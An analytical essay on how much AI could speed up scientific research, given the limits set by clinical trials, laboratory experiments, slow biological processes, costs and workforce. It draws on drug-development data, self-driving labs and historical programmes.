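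If AI could instantly do all the thinking that comes before human trials, it would save at most 5.5 of the 16 years it takes to develop a drug, and only if the laboratory and animal tests disappeared too. Development would then take 10.5 years, a speedup of 1.5 times. If half of the 5.5 years is laboratory work that still has to happen, which is only a guess, the speedup would be 1.2 times.

Better candidates would help more, but mainly by increasing the number of drugs that succeed. If AI halved the failure rate at each stage from Phase I onwards, 37% of the drugs entering trials would reach the market, 4.7 times as many as now, but each would still take 10.5 years.

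Fewer failures save time when each failure delays the next attempt. Imagine a company that starts designing a new candidate only after the previous one has failed. An average attempt spends 4.8 years in trials and review, because most drugs drop out early, and the company needs about 12.7 attempts. Ignoring candidates that fail before they reach people, it would wait

12.7 × (5.5 + 4.8) ≈ 131 years

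for an approved drug. With half the failures, an average attempt lasts longer, 7.2 years, but the company needs only 2.7 of them.

| | One successful drug | One candidate after another |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 16 years | 131 years |
| Instant preclinical work | 10.5 years | 61 years |
| Instant preclinical work and half the failures | 10.5 years | 19 years |

The combined speedup is 1.5 in the first case and almost 7 in the second. In practice, the industry tests many candidates at once. But research on a poorly understood disease is partly sequential, because scientists use the results of one failed trial to decide what to try next. For such diseases, choosing better targets could save far more time than designing candidates faster.

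### AI-designed drugs so far

Early results show that AI can shorten the design stage, but don't yet show that it has halved the number of failures in trials. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues counted trials of molecules that AI helped discover. By the end of 2023, 21 out of 24 had succeeded in Phase I and 4 out of 10 in Phase II. The Phase I rate is far above the industry's 52%. However, companies sometimes drop drugs for commercial reasons, and a safe drug may still not work. The Phase II result could easily be luck, because if each of the ten drugs had the usual 29% chance of success, four or more would succeed about a third of the time.

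The best-known case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and design the molecule, and had a candidate within 18 months. Phase I began in early 2022 and the first Phase II results came in late 2024, so the human trials took almost twice as long as the design. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air on average than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the true effect could be much smaller.

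Other drugs have failed. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment didn't beat placebo in a Phase II trial in 2023. In May 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up hadn't confirmed the early signs of benefit. The most advanced success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that met its main goals in two Phase III trials, as Takeda announced in December 2025. Its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. By the end of 2025, regulators hadn't approved any drug that AI had designed from scratch.

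### Which delays are biological?

The COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly trials can go. Chinese researchers published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the sequence for their vaccine. They could do this because scientists had spent years working on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the type of molecule the vaccine uses. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved those two days, but not the 340 days between the finished design and 18 December, when American regulators authorised the vaccine.

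The 340 days divide as follows:

- 63 days to make the vaccine and give the first dose to a volunteer
- 133 days of early trials before the large trial began
- 112 days until the large trial's first results
- 32 days until authorisation.

Part of this time was biological. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the researchers counted infections only from 14 days after the second dose, so infections in a volunteer's first six weeks didn't count toward the main result. Then enough people had to catch the virus. The first analysis used 95 cases among 30,000 volunteers. If the infection had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed ten times as many volunteers or much more time. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose.

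Before 2020, a new vaccine usually took around ten years, and the fastest, against mumps, took about four. In 2020, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped their trials, and regulators examined the data as they arrived. People's immune systems didn't respond any faster, so much of the usual decade must come from money, caution and organisation. But other vaccines have also faced harder scientific problems. Researchers have tried for 40 years to develop one against HIV, for example, without success.

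Trials of ordinary drugs can be faster too. In March 2020 the British RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient nine days after its organisers drafted the plan. By mid-June the researchers had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. They followed each patient for 28 days, and the whole trial of that drug took about 100 days.

Trials of treatments for chronic diseases take longer. The main trial of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, took about 42 months from its start in March 2019 to its first results. Recruiting 1,795 patients took 24 of those months, and each patient then had 18 months of treatment. If all of them had joined on the first day, the trial would have taken 18 months, which is 2.3 times faster. To go below 18 months, researchers would need an earlier sign that reliably predicts whether a patient's memory will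 decline more slowly.

If better organisation halved the 10.5 years of trials and review, and preclinical work took no time, a typical new drug would take a little over five years, a third of the time it takes today. On a logarithmic scale, at least half of that improvement would come from better organisation, which AI might help with but which also depends on regulators, hospitals and volunteers.

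### Few studies time the steps

Even in drug development, the records mostly show when a stage began and ended, but not how much of that time scientists spent thinking, how much they spent on experiments, or how long the project waited in a queue. Direct measurements are even rarer outside medicine.

In a 2018 survey, American researchers with federal grants estimated that they spent 44% of their research time on administrative requirements. AI could probably take over much of that paperwork, but the survey didn't measure how often projects had to wait for it.

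OpenAI's own measurements show that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number of experiments per person was at a record high. DeBardeleben notes that extra computing may explain part of the increase, and that more experiments don't necessarily mean more progress. The times for Navier–Stokes, 88 hours of solving and 17 hours of checking, are a more direct comparison, but they cover only one problem.

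In May 2025 MIT said that it had no confidence in the data behind a widely cited study that had seemed to fill the gap. In the study, released in 2024, a doctoral student at MIT reported how an AI tool had changed the output and working time of more than 1,000 materials scientists at a large American company.

A better study would follow a few hundred projects and record every day whether each was waiting for an idea, a person, a machine, a permit or a result. The fraction of time spent thinking would give a rough value for f in Amdahl's law. The study should also record which experiments the scientists would have skipped if they had had more time to think, because time records can't show how many experiments were necessary.

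## How much faster can laboratory experiments be made?

Laboratories can speed up their experiments by running more at once, learning more from each one, or shortening the latency, the time one experiment takes from start to result. Suppose a chemist is trying to make a new ceramic, and each recipe spends a day in the furnace. With 100 furnaces, she gets 100 results a day. With an instrument that records what forms in the powder as it heats, she might need only a fifth as many attempts. But if each recipe depends on the result of the one before, she has to wait a day between them, however many furnaces she has.

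### Robots that run more experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales built an early example, Adam, and described it in 2009. Biochemists knew that certain reactions took place in yeast, but not which genes coded for the enzymes responsible. Adam's software proposed candidate genes, and its robots grew strains that lacked one of them, with and without particular nutrients. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and King's group judged that the results supported 12 of the hypotheses. Adam could start about 1,000 experiments a day, but a single culture could take up to five days to grow.

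In 2020 Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robotic chemist, a one-armed robot on wheels that worked with ordinary laboratory instruments. The group used it to search for a better mixture for producing hydrogen from water with light. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, varying ten ingredients, and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. *Infrastructure First* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual rate for a person at a few experiments a day, and rarely more than ten in organic chemistry.

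Much of this advantage comes from longer working hours. Liu and colleagues report that their own robotic station for testing water quality moves at about human speed but completes 40 to 45 tests a day, compared with 12 to 15 for a skilled person, because it doesn't get tired. Other systems gain more by making each experiment tiny. The drug company Recursion uses plates with 1,536 small wells for cells and can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

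Berkeley's A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials from powders, shows that running experiments quickly isn't enough. Its software suggests recipes based on published ones, and robots mix and heat the powders, then examine the product with X-rays. If a recipe fails, the software proposes another. In November 2023 the A-Lab's team reported that the lab had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of 58 target compounds, which the team described as new.

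Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which similar elements mix at random, a problem chemists also found in some of the crystals predicted by AI. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. *Nature* later corrected the paper. The robots had worked quickly, but the software had wrongly counted some of their products as successes.

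### GPT-5 and the new companies

The largest published test of a language model in charge of a robotic laboratory comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that runs experiments for customers over the internet. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures, each in four copies. Robots filled the wells, incubated them for about 20 hours and measured the glow, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next plates.

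In six months the system tested about 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published mixture. But GPT-5 had a lot of help. After the third of six rounds, people improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper that described the best published mixture. The results then improved sharply. Smith and colleagues calculated the $698 from that paper instead of testing the old mixture alongside the new ones. They also didn't report how well random mixtures or an ordinary optimisation program would have done on the same plates.

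The work had not been peer reviewed when Ginkgo announced it, according to ManufacturingTomorrow. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein in one system and that people had to handle the reagents and improve the procedures. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, it produced enough of six to see with a standard laboratory stain.

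The experiment also shows that small tests can give misleading results. The mixtures produced several times more protein in tubes than in the tiny wells, probably because more oxygen reached them. Of the six mixtures that did best in tubes, the cheapest made the least protein in the wells, so a laboratory that used only the wells might have discarded it.

OpenAI also worked with the chemistry company Molecule.one to improve a reaction that drug designers use to join two kinds of molecule. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of ingredients, and 11 gave higher yields than before. GPT-5.4 proposed the topic and the hypothesis, but people approved the experiments and made minor corrections.

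The best-funded start-ups have published much less evidence. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first round to build robotic laboratories for materials and physics. Financial Express' *IITian rejects Meta's million-dollar job offer to launch an Nvidia-backed startup* describes the company's plans for mixing and testing powders but no results. Lila Sciences says it developed an experimental cancer treatment for about 1% of what the leading rival effort cost, but Scientific American notes that this claim comes from the company's own case study and that nobody has independently confirmed it. Radical AI can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day, according to Rock-Torcivia's *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (2026), but this rate doesn't measure how many of the alloys are useful.

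### How software chooses the next experiment

The software in these laboratories often fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each untested experiment x, the model gives a predicted result, μ(x), and an uncertainty, s(x). One common rule is to choose the experiment with the highest value of

μ(x) + κ × s(x),

where κ is a number that determines how adventurous the software is.

Suppose κ is 1 and the best recipe so far has a yield of 60%. Recipe A is very similar to that one, and the model predicts a yield of 60%, give or take 2 points. Recipe B is unlike anything in the data, and the model predicts 55%, give or take 10 points. A scores 62 and B scores 65, so the software picks B. If the errors follow a normal curve, B has a 16% chance of yielding more than 65%, while A has less than a 1% chance.

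When the goal is to answer a question instead of finding the best recipe, the software can choose the test that should teach it the most. A yes-or-no test with a probability p of a yes provides, on average,

−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits

of information. That is one bit when p is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when p is 99%. A dozen tests with nearly certain results therefore teach about as much as one test that could go either way.

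Several groups have measured how many experiments such methods save. In 2004 King's group tested an earlier robot scientist on the functions of yeast genes. Choosing informative experiments cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest one, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, but the robot did only about as well as people. In 2021 Benjamin Shields and colleagues had 50 chemists compete with software to find the best conditions for a reaction whose results the researchers already had. The chemists made better first choices, but on average the software had overtaken them by the third batch of five experiments.

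A later review by Adedire Adesiji, Keith Brown and colleagues found that self-driving laboratories typically needed about a sixth as many experiments as a simpler strategy, usually choosing experiments at random. The savings tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust. Good scientists don't choose experiments at random, so the saving compared with them is probably smaller.

A superintelligence would choose experiments better, but it would still need about 20 yes-or-no tests on average to find the right answer among a million equally likely possibilities, since each test provides at most one bit of information. To need fewer, it would have to use existing data to rule out possibilities in advance, or use measurements that return more than a yes or a no. For example, a new furnace at the A-Lab will allow measurements throughout each reaction instead of only on the finished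 powder.

Experimental results are often less informative than a clear yes or no. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. Halving the random error in a noisy measurement takes four times as many repeats.

### Tests in parallel or one after another

Running tests in parallel saves time but usually requires more tests. Suppose a toxicologist wants to find the lowest of a million possible doses at which a chemical starts to kill cells. If she tests one dose at a time, she should start with the middle dose. The result eliminates half of the possibilities, and she can then do the same with the remaining half.

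With k tests in each round, she can divide the remaining range into k + 1 parts, and the results show which part contains the threshold. After r rounds she has narrowed the range by a factor of (k + 1)^r, so she needs

r = log(1,000,000) / log(k + 1)

rounds, rounded up. If each round takes a week, this gives:

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 weeks |
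| 3 | 10 | 30 | 10 weeks |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 6 weeks |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 3 weeks |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 2 weeks |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 1 week |

Running 99 tests per round instead of one makes the search almost seven times faster but takes 15 times as many tests in total. Cutting the time further, from three weeks to one, multiplies the number of tests by over 3,000. Each test provides about one bit when she runs them one at a time, but only 0.07 bits on average when she runs 99 per round, because most of those tests are far from the threshold.

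The best size for a round of experiments depends on how long it takes to analyse the results and plan the next round. A team that needs a month for this will prefer a few large rounds. An AI that can do it in minutes can use smaller rounds and save materials without losing much time.

How much parallel tests help depends on the question. A company that wants to know which of 1,000 unrelated compounds kill a bacterium can test them all at once without wasting any tests. Parallel tests help much less when each result determines what to ask next. For a chain of ten experiments with two possible outcomes each, a laboratory would have to run 1,023 experiments to cover every path in one round. It would also have to plan them all in advance, which is rarely possible when a result suggests an idea nobody had before.

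### How much of the wait is necessary?

Much of the delay in today's laboratory experiments has nothing to do with chemistry or biology. In the Ginkgo project, six rounds of 20-hour incubations would have taken five days if all the plates in each round had run together, but the project took six months. Smith and colleagues don't say exactly where the rest of the time went, but some of it went on preparing and running hundreds of plates, buying new ingredients and fixing problems such as chemicals that settled out of solution. If everything except the incubation had been instant, the project would have gone about 36 times faster. This supports Loosemore and Goertzel's argument that experiments could run much faster than they do in today's laboratories.

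Setting up a robot can also take longer than the experiment. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a robot for battery research lets scientists do 5 to 10 times as many experiments as they could by hand, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*. But a scientist and an engineer may need weeks to work out its instructions. The laboratory built an AI system, AutoLabs, to write these instructions. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the robot could fully carry out two of the five test experiments.

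AI has already shortened the design stage of some laboratory work. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that designed 92 small antibody-like molecules against COVID-19 variants in a few days, a job that would take people weeks or months. People still did the laboratory tests. The agents had no information about the laboratory's equipment and sometimes suggested impractical experiments.

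Better organisation can't remove every wait, because some processes are inherently slow. Researchers try to avoid these waits by using a proxy, a quicker measurement that predicts the result they care about.

| Process | Typical wait | Possible proxy | What the proxy can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell division | About a day for many human cells | Faster-growing cells, such as yeast | Biology that yeast doesn't share with people |
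| Ageing | Two to three years in mice, decades in people | Chemical marks on DNA that change with age | Whether changing the marks makes anyone live longer |
| Corrosion | Years or decades | Tests in hotter or saltier conditions | Damage that happens only in ordinary conditions |
| Long-term toxicity | Two years for a standard cancer study in rats | A test for mutations in bacteria, which takes a few days | Chemicals that cause cancer without damaging DNA |

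More laboratories wouldn't shorten any of these waits. Studying a thousand groups of mice instead of one makes small effects easier to detect, but the mice age no faster. Careful planning can sometimes shorten the wait. In 2009 American researchers reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice that were already 20 months old when treatment began. Because the mice were old at the start, the researchers didn't have to wait a whole lifetime after the first dose.

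For materials, engineers often use heat to speed up ageing. Many chemical reactions go faster at higher temperatures by a factor of

exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)],

where E is the energy barrier of the reaction, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the ordinary and raised temperatures in kelvins. For a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, heating a component from 25°C to 85°C speeds up the damage 96 times, so 38 days in an oven represent ten years of use. But if the barrier is really 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is only 26, and the same 38 days represent less than three years. The engineer would certify a part for ten years that she had tested for three. Heat can also cause damage that would never occur at room temperature, or dry out the moisture that causes rust.

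Someone therefore has to check a proxy against the slow process at least once. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a known warning sign of sudden death. In a later trial that measured deaths, 7.7% of the patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo. A superintelligence could look for better proxies in decades of medical and engineering records, which already include long-term outcomes. It would find fewer such records for a new kind of drug or alloy.

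### Yudkowsky and Soares's list

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that a very fast thinker would sometimes have to wait for results, but lists ways to wait less. Besides the two discussed earlier, thinking harder about old data and building a device that works under any of the ten best guesses, it lists ways to make tests faster.

A fast thinker might find a quicker test that is just as reliable, as researchers did for tuberculosis. Doctors used to grow the bacteria for weeks to find out whether a patient's infection resisted the drug rifampicin. A genetic test now gives the answer in about two hours. The test works because researchers had already learned, partly by growing bacteria, which mutations cause resistance.

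The supplement also suggests running many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. If each test is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of nine is right 98% of the time. But repeating the test doesn't remove an error that they all share. Ginkgo's small wells all get too little oxygen, for example, so a thousand copies of the same test would give the same misleading result.

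Another suggestion is to combine many tests and work out the individual results by reasoning. Suppose one blood sample in 1,000 carries an infection. A laboratory can mix the samples in groups of 32, test each mixture, and then test individual samples only from the positive groups. This takes about 63 tests per 1,000 samples instead of 1,000, but it requires two rounds. Biologists similarly switch off thousands of different genes in one dish of cells and use genetic labels to identify which gene changed in each cell. A better thinker could probably work out the results of more complicated mixtures. Combining tests works less well when the treatments affect one another, or when a patient can safely take only one of them.

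The most ambitious idea is to order a single bacterium that can make every drug the AI wants to test, and to control bacteria by radio. Bacteria are good at making proteins and some other natural products, but many drugs are made with chemical reactions that no known bacterium can carry out. Engineering a yeast to make the ingredients of one malaria drug took about 150 person-years, by a common estimate. Radio control would save the time people spend moving samples, but the bacterium would still take minutes to make a protein and longer to divide.

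### The Human Genome Project

The supplement cites the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, as evidence that clever people can remove such delays. According to the supplement, the project was due to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the last two years.

The dates and the budget are right. The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 and announced that it had finished in April 2003, at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. About 8% of the genome was still missing, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines couldn't sequence. Other researchers filled nearly all of these gaps in 2022.

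The claim about the last two years is wrong if "mapped" means sequenced. In early 1999 the project had finished about 15% of the sequence. By June 2000 it had a rough draft covering about 90%, and it spent most of the remaining three years correcting errors and closing gaps. The fast period lasted little more than a year, which is shorter than the supplement claims, but it followed eight years of preparation.

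Sequencing the human genome took machines, money and people as well as good ideas. Sequencing machines that could load samples automatically arrived in the late 1990s, and the largest centres bought many of them. Celera, a private company, announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome first, using about 300 of the same machines. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, responded by greatly increasing its funding for the public project. The work involved 20 centres in six countries, and the paper on the finished sequence credits more than 2,800 people.

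These changes mostly increased the number of experiments running at once. A machine still took hours to read a batch of DNA fragments, each only several hundred letters long, but hundreds of machines could work at the same time because each fragment could be read without waiting for the others. The project is good evidence that tasks can be sped up when they divide into independent pieces, but it provides little evidence about a study of ageing, where extra machines can't produce results sooner.

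The time needed to sequence a single genome fell later. In 2022 a team led by Stanford University sequenced a patient's genome in about five hours, compared with 13 years for the Human Genome Project. The comparison slightly overstates how much the machines have improved, because software can now fit the fragments to the finished genome instead of assembling them from scratch. But it shows how much faster an experiment can become over two decades when the underlying chemistry takes only seconds.

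## How many people, how much equipment and how much money would fast progress need?

Millions of AI researchers would have far more experiments to run than today's laboratories could handle, even though robots can speed up the work. Someone would have to pay for new laboratories, equip them, and find people or machines to work in them.

The US National Science Foundation estimates that the world spent $3.1 trillion on research and development in 2022, about 2% of its output. The United States spent $923 billion of this and China $812 billion. These are purchasing-power dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. UNESCO counted the equivalent of 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018. In the European Union, technicians and other support staff make up about a third of research staff. If the same is true elsewhere, about 13 million people work in research.

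Staff account for about 70% of research spending, according to NSF data cited in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The rest pays for materials, services, equipment and buildings. But these figures cover much more than experiments. About two-thirds of American research spending goes on developing products and processes, and much of that is software. Official statistics don't show how much the world spends on physical experiments, so any estimate is partly guesswork.

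### What ten times as many experiments would cost

The estimate below makes these assumptions:

- The world spends $3 trillion a year on research, and half of it goes to fields that depend on physical experiments. The half is a guess.
- In those fields, staff account for 70% of the cost, materials and services for 20%, and equipment and buildings for 10%. The split between the last two is a guess.
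- Staff spend half their time on hands-on work, which is also a guess. AI does everything else for free.
- Prices stay the same however many experiments people run.

For laboratories with robots, it also assumes that each hour of hands-on work produces five times as many experiments, the low end of what Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reports for its battery robot. Each instrument is assumed to do three times as many tests because robots work longer hours, as Liu and colleagues found with their water-testing station. Another guess is that robots double the cost of equipment. The last row assumes that AI can learn as much from half as many experiments by choosing them well.

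| Costs in trillions of dollars a year | Hands-on staff | Materials | Equipment and buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's experiments | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Ten times as many, same methods | 5.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| Ten times as many, with robots | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| With robots and better choices | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With today's methods, ten times as many experiments would cost about 6% of the world's output. Robots would roughly halve that cost but couldn't cut it much further, because materials alone would cost $3 trillion. Smaller samples would also help, although the Ginkgo project showed that tiny wells can give misleading results. These estimates depend heavily on guesses. If physical research accounts for a quarter of spending instead of half, every figure in the table halves.

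The 40% saving in the Ginkgo project doesn't belong in this calculation because it was on the cost of the protein, not of the experiments. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports a larger fall in the cost of reagents, from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, but that saving, too, is on protein made with the final recipe.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, according to the *Financial Times*. The extra cost of running ten times as many experiments would be 12 times that amount with today's methods, between five and six times with robots, and about twice with robots and better choices. Adding $725 billion a year to today's spending on experiments would allow 1.7 times as many experiments with today's methods, or 3.4 times as many with robots.

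The first years would cost more, because laboratories have to buy equipment before they can use it. If equipment and buildings last ten years on average, today's stock is worth about $1.5 trillion. The version with robots needs $10 trillion worth, so someone would have to invest another $8.5 trillion before all the experiments could run.

### Who would do the hands-on work?

On the same assumptions, today's experiments take the equivalent of 3.3 million people doing hands-on work full-time. Running ten times as many experiments would take 33 million people with today's methods, still less than 1% of the world's workforce. With robots it would take 6.7 million, about as many as already work in physical research, so those people could do it if AI took over the rest of their jobs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that people, perhaps managed by AI scientists, would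 first move into running experiments and that robots would later replace them.

Much of this work is hard to hand over to AI. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories or outdoors, in fields from nuclear fusion to the study of chimpanzees. The scientists used AI almost entirely at a desk, for tasks such as programming and planning, and gave three main reasons for not using it in their physical work.

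First, mistakes do too much damage. A neuroscientist described spending six months acquiring and training rats and three months building the devices that record their brain activity. Implanting a device takes at least eight hours of surgery, and one bad piece of advice could kill the rat and waste all of that work. Second, many workplaces keep AI out. A fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks from its clean room because they could contaminate it. Third, the scientists rely on skills they can't easily put into words, such as knowing how a fuel capsule feels when they handle it correctly.

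Twelve people can't represent all of science, and these were mostly early in their careers and mostly thinking of chatbots. More reliable AI would weaken their first objection, and cameras or built-in screens would weaken their second. A more lasting obstacle is that researchers do some tasks only once. One participant's company considered automating the placement of fragile clumps of cells under a microscope, but decided that a person was more efficient and reliable. Training a machine for a task done only once is rarely worthwhile, so replacing these scientists would take a robot that can learn a new task almost as quickly as they can.

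### Can AI direct people with no training?

If 33 million people had to run experiments, most of them would be new to the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could guide such people. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete biology tasks, including growing human cells and assembling DNA. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

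AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with growing cells, where 69% of people with it succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though chance could explain the difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to show than to describe.

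The trial can't rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

Poor manual skill also doesn't explain all of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 used the right pieces of DNA and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, but the researchers report that models from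 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Better advice would therefore have helped, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Their 41% success rate may also overstate how well the others would have done with such a plan, since people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general. A superintelligence that watched through a camera and corrected each movement might do much better, but the trial didn't test anything like that. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos, also describes a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, as often the main barrier for untrained people.

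Untrained workers have done well when engineers reduced the job to one repeated task. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, separated uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee with machines called calutrons. Young women, many of them just out of high school, kept the needles on the machines' dials within range without knowing what the machines did. When managers compared their output with that of the physicists who had developed the machines, the women produced more. AI could probably organise many routine experiments this way. New experiments would be harder to organise like this, because nobody yet knows which measurements matter.

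### What laboratory robots can do

Most laboratory robots are built around repeated tasks. Ginkgo's robots are one-armed machines in glass cases, each holding one instrument, with a track that carries samples between them, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty said that people chose the goal of the company's project with GPT-5 and set the limits of its experiments, according to Buntz (2026), *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*. Robots also need maintenance, which graduate students can do remotely, according to the headline of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

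The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a common trade-off. Some laboratories connect AI closely to machines that can make only a few kinds of movement, while others have more dexterous robots that are hard to connect to AI. Operating the equipment also takes more than knowing the science. In tests on an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface with a tiny probe, models that answered questions well didn't reliably operate the instrument well.

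General-purpose robots could work with equipment made for people, but in 2025 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compared their dexterity to that of "an extremely drunk person". Price may be a smaller obstacle. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. He calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced workers paid $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in

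30,000 / (30 × 24) ≈ 42 days.

This leaves out electricity, repairs and computing, and it assumes that the robot works as well as a person. A robot that spoils one rat surgery in ten would be expensive to use even if its purchase price were low.

### What money can't buy quickly

Even with unlimited money, a new laboratory would have to wait for some of the things it needs:

| Resource | Example | Time |
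|---|---|---|
| Beam time | Upgrading the Advanced Photon Source, an American X-ray facility, for $815 million | 14 years from first approval to new X-rays |
| Secure laboratories | The $1.25 billion National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas | 14 years from choosing the site to the opening ceremony |
| Research animals | Breeding a macaque monkey and raising it to maturity | About 4 years |
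| Trained staff | An American doctorate in science | About 6 years |

Beam time is time on a shared machine such as an X-ray source or a large laser. Fusion scientists told Hou and colleagues that they might get only ten chances to take a measurement and that collecting enough data for one experiment could take years. More money can buy more time on an existing machine, but other researchers then get less.

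Paying more for laboratory monkeys doesn't quickly increase their supply, because young monkeys take time to mature. When China stopped exporting them in 2020, just as vaccine developers needed more, prices in the United States rose several-fold.

Much of the waiting for facilities comes from budgets, reviews and permits. Installing the new parts of the Advanced Photon Source took it out of service for only about a year. The Kansas laboratory went through repeated safety reviews because it studies dangerous animal diseases in cattle country and its opponents worried about leaks. A government in a hurry could skip some of these steps, at greater risk. It could also train people for one technique in months instead of giving them a six-year general education.

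### How fast research has grown before

The Manhattan Project grew from a small programme in the summer of 1942 to about 125,000 workers two years later, and tested a bomb in July 1945. It cost about $2 billion at the time. Most of this went on building and running the factories that made uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% went on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs.

The Apollo programme grew more slowly but became larger. NASA and its contractors employed about 47,000 people in 1960 and 411,000 in 1965, nearly nine times as many. The programme landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969 and cost about $25 billion, before adjusting for inflation. If the world's laboratories grew as fast as this workforce, they could reach ten times their present size in a little over five years.

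That would be much harder for the whole world than it was for NASA. Each programme took about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service, while the tenfold increase with robots would take about 3% of the world's output. NASA could also hire experienced engineers from companies that made aircraft and missiles. If every field expanded at once, they would all compete for the same technicians and instruments.

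Growth in funding can also cause problems when it stops. The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, from $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion. Universities hired more scientists and built more laboratories, which then needed grants. When the budget stopped growing, the share of applications that won funding fell from about 30% to about 20%.

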